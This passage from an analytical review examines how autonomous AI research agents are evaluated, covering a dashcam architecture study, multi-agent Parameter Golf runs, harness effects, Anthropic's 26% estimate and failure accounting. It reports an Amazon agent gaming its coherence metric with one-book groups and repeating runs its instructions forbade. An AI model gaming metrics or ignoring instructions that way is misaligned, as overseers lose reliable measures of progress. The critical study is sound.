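The count also covers only each model's best-scoring run on a task. It leaves out new ideas that scored lower than standard ones, so agents may propose novel ideas more often than 1.2% of the time. The tasks reward speed or accuracy and have known standard solutions, which gives agents little reason to risk trying something new.

The examples in the judge's instructions show that high scores don't require novelty. On one task, an agent trained an image generator to imitate a visual style and got the maximum score of 1.0 by changing only constants, such as the learning rate and image resolution. On a task about speeding up text search, a GPT agent replaced the search method with a textbook one, while a Claude agent combined about a dozen techniques over more than 20 rounds. Both scored 1.0. An evaluator who cares only about verified gain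 would rate these solutions equally, but one interested in discovery would count none of them.

### The study of 10,469 experiments

In the largest study of this question, published by Xiaoyi Li in March 2026, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed models to detect collisions in dashcam videos over 27 days. Each design combined a backbone (a pretrained model that turns video frames into features), an encoder that tracks changes over time, and training settings. Li reports that architecture explained 94% of the variance in performance and concludes that the agents were searching for architectures, not just tuning.

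The 94% is not the share of proposals that changed the architecture. It is

η² = variation between architectures / total variation

where an architecture is a combination of backbone and encoder. Suppose a loop runs 50 trials with a backbone that scores about 0.5 and then 50 with one that scores about 0.9, and that tuning moves the scores by only about 0.02 within each set. Architecture would explain more than 99% of the variance, even though the agent changed it only once and spent almost every other trial on tuning.

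The figure also depends on how many experiments each architecture had. With ten each, architecture explained 50%. Among experiments that used the best backbone, V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%. Most of the effect therefore comes from the single decision to use a backbone trained on video instead of still images. The paper also reports 75% on a second dataset, but those 31 experiments used random configurations, so the result is evidence about the task, not the agents.

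The agents mostly chose from lists of six backbones, five encoders and four ways of combining features over time, which classical optimizers can also do. They went beyond the lists when they combined three backbones in one model, and the best of these designs ranked tenth. Some of the architectural variety came from the instructions, because the prompt required at least one idea without the leading backbone and one without the leading encoder.

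A more serious problem is that the agents had a head start in the comparison with random search. After 50 experiments, their best design had an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. (Average precision measures how well the model ranks collisions above other clips, and 1 is perfect.) But the count for the agents starts after the last of several bug fixes, by which time they had already run thousands of experiments and settled on V-JEPA 2, while random search started from scratch. The paper also says that the agents found better regions than Bayesian methods, but its TPE baseline only chose among configurations that the agents had already tried.

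The bugs make it hard to credit the agents with the progress over the whole project. The evaluation had used the wrong data split, and the program had ignored the agents' choices of loss function and pooling method. A final bug caused videos to be processed differently in evaluation than in training. As people fixed these bugs over three days, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925. Li acknowledges that the fixes caused most of the improvement over the whole project and bases the main analysis on the 3,003 experiments that followed.

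Only 1,337 of the 10,469 experiments have complete configuration records, and the 94% comes from 838 experiments. Some of the other numbers conflict. The paper says the first bug affected 8,730 experiments, but those and the 3,003 after the last fix add up to more than the total. It also gives the best average precision as 0.9245 in its headline result and 0.985 to 0.990 in its comparison of search methods, without explaining the difference. If both used the same measure, random search would have beaten the headline design within 50 trials.

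The author is also connected to Orze, the tool that ran the experiments. The contact address in the paper is a Hotmail account named orze.ai, and the product's website is at orze.ai. According to Orze's package page, the autonomous research agents come only with the orze-pro add-on, which requires a license key according to the installation instructions. This connection is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

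According to the paper, the experiment data is public, so other researchers could count how often the agents changed the backbone, the encoder or only a number, which the 94% figure does not measure. They could do this for the experiments with complete records by comparing each configuration with the one it was based on.

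## How the work is divided among agents, software and people

In the dashcam study, much of the progress came from people repairing the evaluation while the agents searched. In other loops, too, agents propose the edits, the harness controls what they see and which results they build on, and people write the instructions. If evaluators credit the whole gain to the agent, users can't tell what would happen with one agent instead of ten, a different harness or less preparation.

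### Ten agents or one

The Parameter Golf runs in which Ning and colleagues measured the variety of proposals also show how much a team helps. Each run had 200 trials from the same starting recipe.

| Organization | Best score (lower is better) | Reduction | Improvements | Trials per hour | Hours for 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists | 1.0731 | 0.0079 | 16 | 18.15 | 11 |
| Ten identical agents | 1.0745 | 0.0065 | 10 | 16.79 | 12 |
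| One generalist | 1.0754 | 0.0056 | 14 | 2.26 | 88 |

The single agent achieved 71% of the specialists' gain, so most of the gain didn't require a team. Adding nine identical agents lowered the score by another 0.0009, and giving the ten agents roles lowered it by a further 0.0014. The role instructions also contain research advice, so the 0.0014 doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work. Each arrangement was run only once, so their ranking could change in a repeat.

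### Equal trials or equal time

The team's clearest advantage is speed. Ning and colleagues describe it with the formula

T(N) = N × η / τ

where T(N) is the number of trials per hour with N agents, τ is the time one trial takes, including queueing and logging, and η is the efficiency of working in parallel. The single agent's 2.26 trials per hour make τ about 26.5 minutes. Ten agents that never got in one another's way would complete 22.6 trials per hour. The specialists completed 18.15, so their efficiency was 0.80, and that of the identical agents was 0.74. The agents lost some time because they shared the GPUs, the job queue and the file that holds the record.

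These rates include all submitted trials, even those that fail before using a GPU. At least 32 of the single agent's 200 trials failed this way, so its full trials took longer than 26.5 minutes on average.

The specialists' lead over the single agent is larger at equal time than at equal trials. When the specialists finished their 200 trials after 11 hours, the single agent had completed only about 25. At the same rates, the specialists' full run of 900 trials would have taken about 50 hours, enough for about 112 trials by the single agent. The specialists reached 1.0722 in the full run, while the single agent had done no better than 1.0754 after 200 trials. They therefore lead by at least 0.0032 at equal time, compared with 0.0022 at equal trials.

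But a comparison at equal time gives the team far more hardware. A full trial can occupy eight GPUs for 20 minutes, so the team's 18.15 trials an hour can keep six eight-GPU machines busy. A user with one of these machines could run at most three full-length trials an hour, only a third more than the single agent ran. For that user, the relevant comparison is at equal numbers of trials, which roughly matches GPU time.

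Giving the team and a single agent the same number of trials also puts the team at a disadvantage. A single agent can read every earlier result before it proposes the next edit, but an agent in a team of ten has to start while up to nine other trials are unfinished. The specialists still did better. An evaluator should report the score against both trials and hours, along with the number of GPUs in use.

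### Which roles produced the improvements

All roles within a task submitted similar numbers of trials, but the improvements were less evenly spread.

| Task | Trials per role | Improvements by role | Roles with no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | 84 to 96 | Optimizer, quantization and test-time training 5 each; the other seven roles 21 in total | None |
| NanoChat-D12 | 33 to 45 | Systems 3, schedule 1, architecture 1 | Optimization, data |
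| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | 18 to 21 | Optimization 2, augmentation 1, regularization 1 | Architecture, loss |

These counts are too small to show that the optimizer specialist is worth keeping and the data specialist is not. If the 36 improvements on Parameter Golf had been distributed at random among the ten roles, the role with the most would typically have had six or seven, so a count of 5 is unremarkable. On NanoChat-D12, random assignment would give at least one of the five roles three or more of the five improvements about 29% of the time.

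The same problem affects a comparison that Ning and colleagues use to show the value of the shared trial record. Without the record, the number of roles with an improvement fell from 8 to 2, but the total number of improvements also fell, from 16 to 3. If improvements were spread at random over ten roles, 16 would reach 8.1 roles on average and 3 would reach 2.7. The drop from 8 to 2 roles therefore adds almost no information beyond the drop in total improvements.

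Ning and colleagues also say that specialists built on one another's work. In the full Parameter Golf run, 32 of the 33 improvements with a known parent in the run started from another role's trial. But 90% of links would cross roles even if ten equally active roles picked parents at random. In the run without the record, where agents couldn't read one another's trials, 89% of all parent links crossed roles. The paper treats parent links as ancestry rather than a flow of information.

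### Why a share of improvements is not a share of the credit

Counting improvements by role would not show what each role contributed, even if there were many more improvements to count. One edit can make a later one possible, but the score change logged for each edit measures only its immediate effect.

Suppose a faster attention routine raises a model's score by 1 point. Longer training alone breaks the time limit and gains nothing, but the two together gain 6 points. If an agent adds the faster routine first, the logged gains are 1 point for the routine and 5 for longer training. Yet removing the routine would lose all 6 points. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages an edit's contribution over every order in which the edits could have been added. Here, the faster routine gets (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5 points and longer training gets (5 + 0) / 2 = 2.5.

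Something similar may have happened on NanoChat-D12. A systems agent's rewrite of the attention routine raised CORE from 0.1618 to 0.1695, and a later trial used spare time to train on more text and raised it to 0.2029. In the log, the later trial's gain is more than four times as large. If the rewrite created the spare time, part of that gain should be credited to the rewrite. But the original recipe probably left much of its 90 minutes unused, so longer training might have worked without the rewrite. Researchers could test this by training the original recipe for longer, which would take no more than 12 GPU-hours per trial.

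That test would divide credit between edits, not between roles, because another specialist might have found the same edit later. To measure a role's contribution, researchers would have to rerun the search without it:

contribution = average result of the full team − average result without the role

The full team and the team missing a role need the same total number of trials, so the remaining agents should take over the missing role's trials. On the CIFAR-10 task, five runs of the full team and five without each of its five roles would make 30 runs and use less than 300 GPU-hours in training. On Parameter Golf, the same test with ten roles would take 55 runs and up to about 29,000 GPU-hours at 200 trials per run, so few groups would have enough compute to do it.

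### What the harness contributes

The harness can change a result even when the agents use the same model. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on all 36 tasks. They used Claude Code, each model's native harness (the one made by its developer), and OpenCode, an open-source harness that works with any model. Claude Code is the native harness for Opus.

Changing the harness moved each model's best score from three runs by at most 0.035. The average over three runs (avg@3) changed more. Switching from Claude Code to each model's native harness raised GPT-5.5's avg@3 from 0.663 to 0.682 and Kimi's from 0.587 to 0.642. Switching to OpenCode instead raised them by 0.014 and 0.046, respectively. The other harnesses mainly helped these two models reach their usual best result more often.

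The three models stayed in the same order with every harness, and Li and colleagues conclude that the harness affects reliability more than ranking. But the gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi fell from 0.076 to 0.040 when each used its native harness, so the shared harness accounted for almost half of the larger gap. GPT-5.5's 0.682 also equals the score that put GLM-5.2 second in the main comparison. A shared harness keeps the tools the same, but it may suit some models better than others, so a ranking should include results from at least one other harness.

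Li and colleagues also let an AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, improve the harness over four rounds as it watched LongCat 2.0 work on three system-optimization tasks. It changed only the standing instructions and some hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points. The new rules told the agent to work out what the evaluator rewards, try a larger change when progress stalls, and restore its best version before finishing.

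LongCat's avg@3 rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on the other system-optimization tasks. The 0.06 is the better estimate for new tasks of the same type, because Opus 4.8 had tuned the harness on the first three. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 with the same harness, and there was no clear gain on other types of task. In one run, a hook prompted the agent to reconsider its approach. The agent then switched from Python to C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The agent wrote the faster program, but it might not have tried without the prompt. Crediting the result to LongCat alone would leave out Opus 4.8's contribution.

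The surrounding system may matter much more in open-ended research. For example, Du and Chung's Station system recovered about four times as many of the published findings as a multi-agent version of Codex with the same models. We therefore can't assume that the surrounding system's small effect on peak scores in AutoLab carries over to tasks without a fixed evaluator.

### Rating human involvement by stage

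Some conferences ask how much of a paper came from AI. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents produce a machine-learning paper, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude models from 2025. Three failed. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

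The conference's scale has four levels. A means that people did at least 95% of the work and B that they did 50% to 95%. C means that AI did 50% to 95%, and D that it did at least 95%. These are the ratings for the accepted paper:

| Stage | Rating | What people did, according to the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the hypothesis | C | Defined the area in which to search for ideas |
| Designing experiments | D | Gave high-level approval |
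| Running and analyzing experiments | D | Supplied access tokens for Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets |
| Writing | D | Made a final check and minor edits |

Rating each stage separately is better than calling the whole project autonomous, because it shows that people helped most with the hypothesis. But the ratings give an incomplete picture. Elsewhere in the paper, Trehan and Chopra report that people and Claude Code edited the manuscript in two rounds, the second of which toned down overoptimistic claims. They also say that quality control during writing still needed human intervention. The AI may well have written 95% of the words, but deciding which claims the evidence supports is a large part of writing a paper.

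The scale also has no row for choosing between projects or deciding when to stop. The researchers consulted the people who wrote the papers behind each idea before choosing the four to pursue. The system had an agent to decide what to do after a failed experiment, but it rarely ran because people ended most failed experiments themselves. These decisions take little time, so they barely change the percentage of work attributed to people, but they can have a large effect on the result. A person who rejects nine weak ideas may contribute more than the agent that writes up the tenth.

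### What people prepared for the specialists

The search by Ning and colleagues would get a D on this scale, since no person chose or repaired a trial. But before it started, people supplied the evaluators, roles, prompts, background files and a curated library of earlier code contributions, labeled by technique, role and risk. They also chose the agents' tools and limited each session to 200 tool-use turns.

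The prompts also included short banlists of ideas that had failed in earlier sessions with the same role. If people compiled such a list from previous runs, they chose which lessons the agents started with.

An older pair of runs suggests that preparation can matter as much as the number of agents. In that pair, the single agent achieved 30% of the specialists' gain after 91 trials, compared with 71% after 200 trials in the newer runs. The older single agent ran before the researchers revised the prompts to discourage repeated ideas. The harness and the number of trials also differed, so we can't tell how much the revision helped. Ning and colleagues don't use this pair as their main comparison.

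A user who wants a similar gain on a new task may need people to write new roles, background files and advice first.

### Anthropic's 26% estimate

Companies have begun to estimate how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

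Models can rate far more work than people could read. But a model may give another model too much credit, or mistake an agent that wrote most of the code for one that chose the direction. In the reanalysis by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, one AI judge passed twice as many submissions as another that used the same rubric. Anthropic's estimate could depend just as heavily on which model does the rating.

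February's figure is too low for the rise to be explained by a constant rate of wrongly crediting Claude with work that people led. If the rater had made this mistake for, say, 10% of that work, February's figure would have been about 10% even if Claude had led nothing. But the error rate could have grown, because people probably used agents more in August, which would have created more borderline cases. To test this, people outside Anthropic could rate a random sample of projects from both months without knowing the date or the model's rating.

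The percentage of work Claude leads also depends on how the work is counted. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 projects, each taking an hour, while people lead the other 74, each taking ten hours. Claude then leads 26% of the projects but only 3% of the hours.

The share also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger if AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if people spend a lot of time checking the AI's work.

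In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that question with access to internal evidence. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This doesn't confirm the 26%, because that figure is the share of work led by AI, and more staff or computing power can also raise the pace of development.

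Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR also says that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

Asking employees instead of models would not solve the problem. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, among other things, and its own research had shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If those evaluators can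 draw their own sample and publish the rater's error rate, the 26% figure will be much more informative.

### What an intervention log should contain

A research loop is much easier to check than a company, because software can record nearly everything that happens in it. But the archive that Ning and colleagues released leaves out the event logs and the records of the supervisor, the program that starts and stops sessions. Those files would show whether anyone intervened. The group says nobody did, which may be true, but outsiders can't confirm it from the archive.

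Details of the runs show why the record matters. The throughput figures exclude "human pauses", which suggests that people paused at least one run. The single agent's 200 trials took about 88 hours, so someone must have raised the default 48-hour limit or restarted the run. Both details are consistent with the claim that people chose no trials, but a person who sees the scores and then decides whether to continue has some influence on the result.

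A log that lets others check autonomy would need different records for different claims:

| Claim | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Nobody chose or edited a trial | The agent session behind every submission, each saved version of the code, and every file change made outside a session |
| Nobody changed the rules during the run | Digital fingerprints of the prompts, tools, settings and evaluator at the start and end, with the time of any change |
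| Nobody rescued the run | Every pause, restart, repair and change of budget |
| The run is typical | Every run started on the task, including abandoned ones, and the reason for reporting this one |
| The preparation would carry over to a new task | Every version of the prompts and background files, and the results people had seen when they revised them |

Each entry about a person should include the time, the action, the reason, and what the person knew. For example, a researcher who had seen all the scores might extend the time limit after trial 112 because the search was still improving, while a technician who had seen no scores might restart a broken machine. Extending the limit could favor a successful run, but restarting the machine is unlikely to.

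Software should log human interventions, because people forget small ones and may not regard them as help. It should also number the entries and record its own interruptions. Otherwise, an empty log could mean either that nobody intervened or that logging had stopped.

The strongest check is for another group to run the frozen system on their own machines, without contact with the developers, and see whether it achieves a similar gain. Testing it on a task the developers never used while writing the prompts would also show how much the gain depends on their preparation.

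## How failed trials are counted and used

A chart of the best score so far shows only the trials that set a new record. Where the line is flat, a reader can't tell whether the trials came close or never ran. In the Parameter Golf run without the shared trial record, for example, most trials exceeded the evaluation time limit, so the ideas they tested never got an eligible score. The chart shows a flat line over the last 125 trials, which looks as if the search had run out of ideas.

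In the three main runs of Ning and colleagues, 45 of the 1,197 trials were kept and 592 were valid but didn't beat the best score. The other 560 (47%) had no eligible score. These include 81 CIFAR-10 trials that missed the required accuracy and 38 early Parameter Golf trials that took too long to evaluate. The size limit was the main obstacle in Parameter Golf, especially for the architecture, quantization and tokenizer specialists. NanoChat-D12 had few crashes because checks before each run caught the common errors. The released log lists every trial's status, so readers can sort the remaining 441 by cause.

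The 47% also averages over tasks with very different failure rates. At least 84% of the CIFAR-10 trials failed, compared with about 43% of the trials on the two language-model tasks.

### Four kinds of failure

Failed trials differ in what they can teach the next agent. The statuses in the log fall into four groups:

| Kind of failure | Statuses in the log | What the next agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
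| The code does not run | Crash in training, failure before any GPU time | Which error to avoid, but little about the idea |
| The result breaks a rule | Too large, too much training time, too much evaluation time, accuracy too low | How far the trial was from the limit, and often whether the idea helps |
| The result is valid but does not help | Discard | That this version of the idea did not beat the best score |
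| The environment failed | Bookkeeping fault in the harness | Nothing about the proposal |

The statuses don't fit these groups perfectly. "Failure before any GPU time" covers both a syntax error, which is the agent's fault, and a job that the cluster rejected, which may not be. The harness leaves its own bookkeeping errors out of the list of recent trials so agents don't draw lessons from them.

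An environment fault can also produce a normal-looking score. In the dashcam study by Li, people had to fix several bugs in the evaluation, and most of the experiments run before those fixes would not have been logged as failures.

### How the rules change the count

Small differences in the rules can turn a valid trial into a failure. For example, Parameter Golf trials may exceed the training limit by up to five seconds but may not exceed the evaluation limit at all.

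*Auto Research for Materials* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar loop to improve programs that predict material properties. Only 2 of 701 attempts ended without a score. This doesn't show that the later agents wrote better code, because they used a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on different tasks, and the two counts measure different things. A Parameter Golf submission that is slightly too large counts as a failure even though it has a score.

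When a loop has a fixed amount of time, trials that crash quickly leave time for more trials. Random search ran more trials for this reason in the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, but 56% of them ran out of memory, compared with 11% of TPE's. Random search therefore had about 250 usable trials, while TPE had about 280.

Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* that averages can also leave out failures. They ran AIDE, an agent using GPT-5-mini, ten times on each of nine prediction tasks, and 17 of the 90 runs produced no valid submission. On one task, the six runs that succeeded averaged 0.969. An improved version of the agent succeeded in all ten runs and averaged 0.967. A table of averages would rank the improved version slightly lower, although it is clearly more useful.

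Counting each failed run as zero creates the opposite problem, because a higher completion rate can look like an improvement in the models. The paper reports that adding advice on hyperparameter tuning raised the score on the same task by as much as 0.388, and it treats this as evidence that the agent had tuned too little. But six runs at 0.969 and four at zero average 0.581, which is 0.388 lower than if all ten had scored 0.969. The same calculation reproduces the reported gain of 0.218 on another task, where three of ten runs had failed. On these two tasks, the advice seems to have helped runs finish without making the resulting models better. Evaluators should report the share of runs that finish separately from the average score of those that do.

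### Two failures that led to improvements

Trial 587 of the main Parameter Golf run tested z-loss, an extra loss term that applies only while the model trains during evaluation. The trial scored 1.072431 bits per byte, but the submission was 2,056 bytes over the size limit.

Trial 596 kept the z-loss and made the code smaller, since code counts toward the size limit along with the model. The submission was 15,995,930 bytes, and its score of 1.072251 became the new best. Later refinements lowered the score to the final 1.072210. The record had shown exactly how far over the size limit the earlier attempt was, so agents could see that the idea worked and needed only a small reduction in size.

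On the CIFAR-10 task, trial 60 was fast but narrowly missed the required accuracy, at 95.956%. Trial 70 kept the same recipe but shortened the warmup, the phase in which the learning rate rises to its peak, from 10% of training to 5%. Accuracy rose to 96.008%, and this became the final recipe.

This second repair may have been luck. Accuracy rose by 0.052 percentage points, or 52 more correct answers out of 100,000. If accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.045 points, so trial 60 might have passed on new seeds without any change.

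### Measuring how often failures help

Ning and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate how the loop works, so the cases don't show how often a failure leads to a gain.

Evaluators can't tell whether a failed trial contributed to a later keep by counting how often keeps come soon after failures. About 4% of trials were keeps in both tasks. If keeps fell at random, about a third of all stretches of ten trials would contain at least one, whatever came before them. Trial 596 came nine trials after trial 587, and trial 70 came ten after trial 60, so the timing alone is no evidence of a connection.

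A better measure starts from a complete list of failures. Evaluators could take every trial that broke a rule but scored better than the best valid trial at the time, and call it a blocked improvement. Then

conversion rate = blocked improvements that later became keeps / all blocked improvements

Evaluators would have to decide in advance when two trials count as the same idea, and the people who match the trials shouldn't know which ones the loop kept. Outside evaluators would have to rely on the written hypotheses and parent numbers, because the released archive has code only for kept trials and final recipes.

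Even a high conversion rate wouldn't show that the failure messages helped, because an agent might have found the repair anyway. To test this, researchers could run two versions of the loop, one that shows agents the full reason for each failure and one that shows them only that a trial failed. The difference between the conversion rates would measure how much the reasons helped.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

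Failed trials matter more when each trial takes hours. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of work on two systems for Amazon's book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments.

System A represents each book as a list of 128 numbers and recommends the books with the most similar lists. Its score, Recall@6, measures how often a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books. An iteration took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. System B sorts books into a hierarchy of groups. Its score, coherence, measures how similar the books in a group are. An iteration took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. One System A iteration cost about 760 times as much as one System B iteration, and roughly five times as much as all the System B iterations together.

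Both systems improved on versions that engineers had tuned by hand. System A's Recall@6 rose from 3.79% to 6.90% on its best evaluation date and averaged 6.18% over 11 dates. System B's coherence rose from 0.348 to 0.735.

The group identified five recurring failures:

| Failure | System A (over 60 iterations) | System B (over 150 iterations) |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure faults, such as crashes and timeouts | 18% of iterations | 37% of iterations in the worst run |
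| Retesting what had already failed | About 5 incidents | At least 6 incidents |
| Small variations on an exhausted idea | 5 or more iterations | 5 or more iterations |
| Choosing experiments without regard to cost | Not counted | 10 iterations |
| Pursuing the metric at the expense of its purpose | Not applicable | No run out of 15 met all three criteria |

The units differ from row to row, so the table can't show which failure was the most common.

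In System B's worst run, the agent submitted batches ten times too large for the evaluator to process within its ten-minute limit. Eleven iterations in a row failed before a person stepped in. In System A, a bug caused 70 million text encodings to run on only one of the available GPUs for more than ten hours.

Written warnings didn't always stop agents from repeating failed trials. System B's agent tested training for 100 epochs at least six times, although its instructions said this caused overfitting and told it not to try again. It also found it could raise coherence by splitting the books into ever smaller groups, many with only one book. The researchers added a limit and further criteria, but no run did well on coherence, genre purity and group size at once. They concluded that the goals conflict, and a person designed a solution outside the model.

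### Amazon's remedies and human interventions

The group added two agents to System A. The Code Fixer rewrites each training script before it runs, and it corrected 14 bugs in its first use. The Criticizer suggests a new direction when the best score has improved by less than 8% over five iterations. The system also stores its findings permanently so later jobs can read them.

System B instead reversed harmful changes after a run, because its iterations were cheap. Checking in advance is worthwhile only if

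chance of preventing a failure × cost of a failed run > cost of the check

A $5 check that prevents a failure 10% of the time would save money if a failed run costs more than $50. An iteration cost hundreds of dollars in System A but only a few dollars in System B, so the check would make sense only for System A.

People also maintained System B's instructions between runs, added the new criteria and changed the search's direction three times. The agent had made about 89% of the final gain, reaching a coherence of 0.691, before the first change of direction. One change lowered the best score to 0.633, and the last raised it to 0.735. The last change also altered the data that describe each book. If the score uses those data, the results before and after that change aren't directly comparable.

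In System A, people redesigned the team of agents during the campaign. The Code Fixer replaced an earlier reviewer agent that had returned unreadable replies 14 times in a row.

This is a company's case report, and nobody ran the same search with and without each remedy. System A's best Recall@6 was 4.17% with one agent, 5.48% after the Code Fixer was added and 6.90% after the Criticizer was added. But Chandran and colleagues added the agents one after another, and they acknowledge that each stage also built on what the earlier stages had found. After one suggestion from the Criticizer, the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three iterations, which makes an effect plausible, but a single episode is weak evidence.

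The group also estimates that the agents saved about eight weeks of engineers' time. As the paper describes it, the calculation adds wasted iterations and repeated tests to the savings, when it should subtract them.

### A controlled test of one remedy

Au and colleagues tested a remedy for repeated failures against a control. AIDE develops a program in many separate branches and normally passes the error from a crash only to the version that repairs it, so other branches run into the same error again.

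The researchers added a shared list of errors. When a program crashes, the system summarizes the error in a note and records which repairs failed and which worked. It adds the relevant notes to the prompt whenever the agent writes or repairs a later version.

| Measure | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Versions that repeated an error from the same run | 46.0% | 7.8% |
| Versions that ran without error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
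| Series of errors that the agent eventually repaired | 86.2% | 96.8% |
| Series that it repaired at the first attempt | 41.4% | 72.4% |
| Average number of attempts | 6.43 | 1.40 |
| Runs with no valid submission | 17 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The number of runs that scored in the top 10% of human entrants rose from 22 to 38. These figures cover every failure in the logs, so they don't depend on selected examples. However, a failure counts as repaired once the program runs again, even if its score doesn't improve.

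The list may not account for all of the improvement, because the new system also abandoned a branch after a timeout. The list apparently wasn't empty at the start, since according to the paper it supplied constraints before the agent had written any code. If the first entries came from earlier runs, the experiment measures preparation as well as learning within a run. The study also used only GPT-5-mini, and a stronger model might repeat fewer errors without the list.

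A record of failures is much less useful if it leaves out their causes. When researchers pushed an agent called ML-Master to tune more hyperparameters, its code crashed. Its memory recorded the crash but not the cause, and the agent kept trying variations of the same broken approach.

### Defining failure before the run

A loop can also require the agent to define failure before it sees the result. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (June 2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 tuned the training of programs that steer a spacecraft, and each proposal had to include a number that would count as failure. After each run, the harness labeled the result as confirmed, regressed or within noise, based on how much the score varied between seeds.

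The harness keeps one log of successful experiments and another of every proposal, including the failed and invalid ones. It rejects any configuration the agent has already tried and ends the search after three failed or invalid proposals in a row. The ban on repeats covers only exact matches, so the agent could still retry a failed configuration with a slightly different learning rate.

In one task, the program had to dock without entering a safety zone. The agent's best configuration met every requirement on all ten fresh seeds, while none of 24 random configurations did. This is good evidence that the final configuration works, but not that writing predictions helped the agent find it, because the researchers didn't run the agent without them.

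The paper doesn't report how often the predicted failures happened. An agent can make its prediction almost meaningless by choosing a lenient threshold. If the best program so far misses its target by 0.1 meters, and the agent says only a miss of more than 5 meters would refute its idea, nearly any result will pass. Evaluators should therefore report how often results crossed the thresholds and how far those thresholds were from the best score.

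### Whether few failures mean timid proposals

An agent can keep its failure rate low by never trying anything risky. The settings agent that Ferreira and colleagues tested ran out of memory in only 1% of trials, but it explored the least and barely improved on the starting recipe. An agent that makes only safe changes can also do well on both the Execution and Feedback Control scores that Li and colleagues use.

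One answer is to weight each failure by its cost:

compute lost = GPU time of trials without an eligible score / GPU time of all trials

The single agent on Parameter Golf had 32 failed edits to the same coefficients that used no GPU time, whereas a trial that exceeds the evaluation limit can use about 2.7 GPU-hours. In the first 200 trials with the shared record, 38 exceeded the limit and used up to 101 GPU-hours in total. Without the record, 123 exceeded it and used up to 328 GPU-hours.

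Losing compute can still be acceptable when an agent tries ambitious changes, so evaluators should report the loss next to the verified gain. Repeating a known failure is harder to defend, because the agent could have read the result in its record. To count such repeats, an evaluator has to compare configurations as well as error messages. For example, Amazon's repeated tests of 100 epochs failed because of overfitting, which doesn't produce an error message.

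Evaluators can also compare failures among changes of similar size. Suppose that two agents each submit 100 trials:

| Agent | Small changes that failed | Large changes that failed | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 9 of 90 (10%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 15% |
| Bold agent | 4 of 40 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 28% |

The bold agent fails almost twice as often overall, but only because it attempts more large changes. It is just as reliable on small changes and more reliable on large ones.
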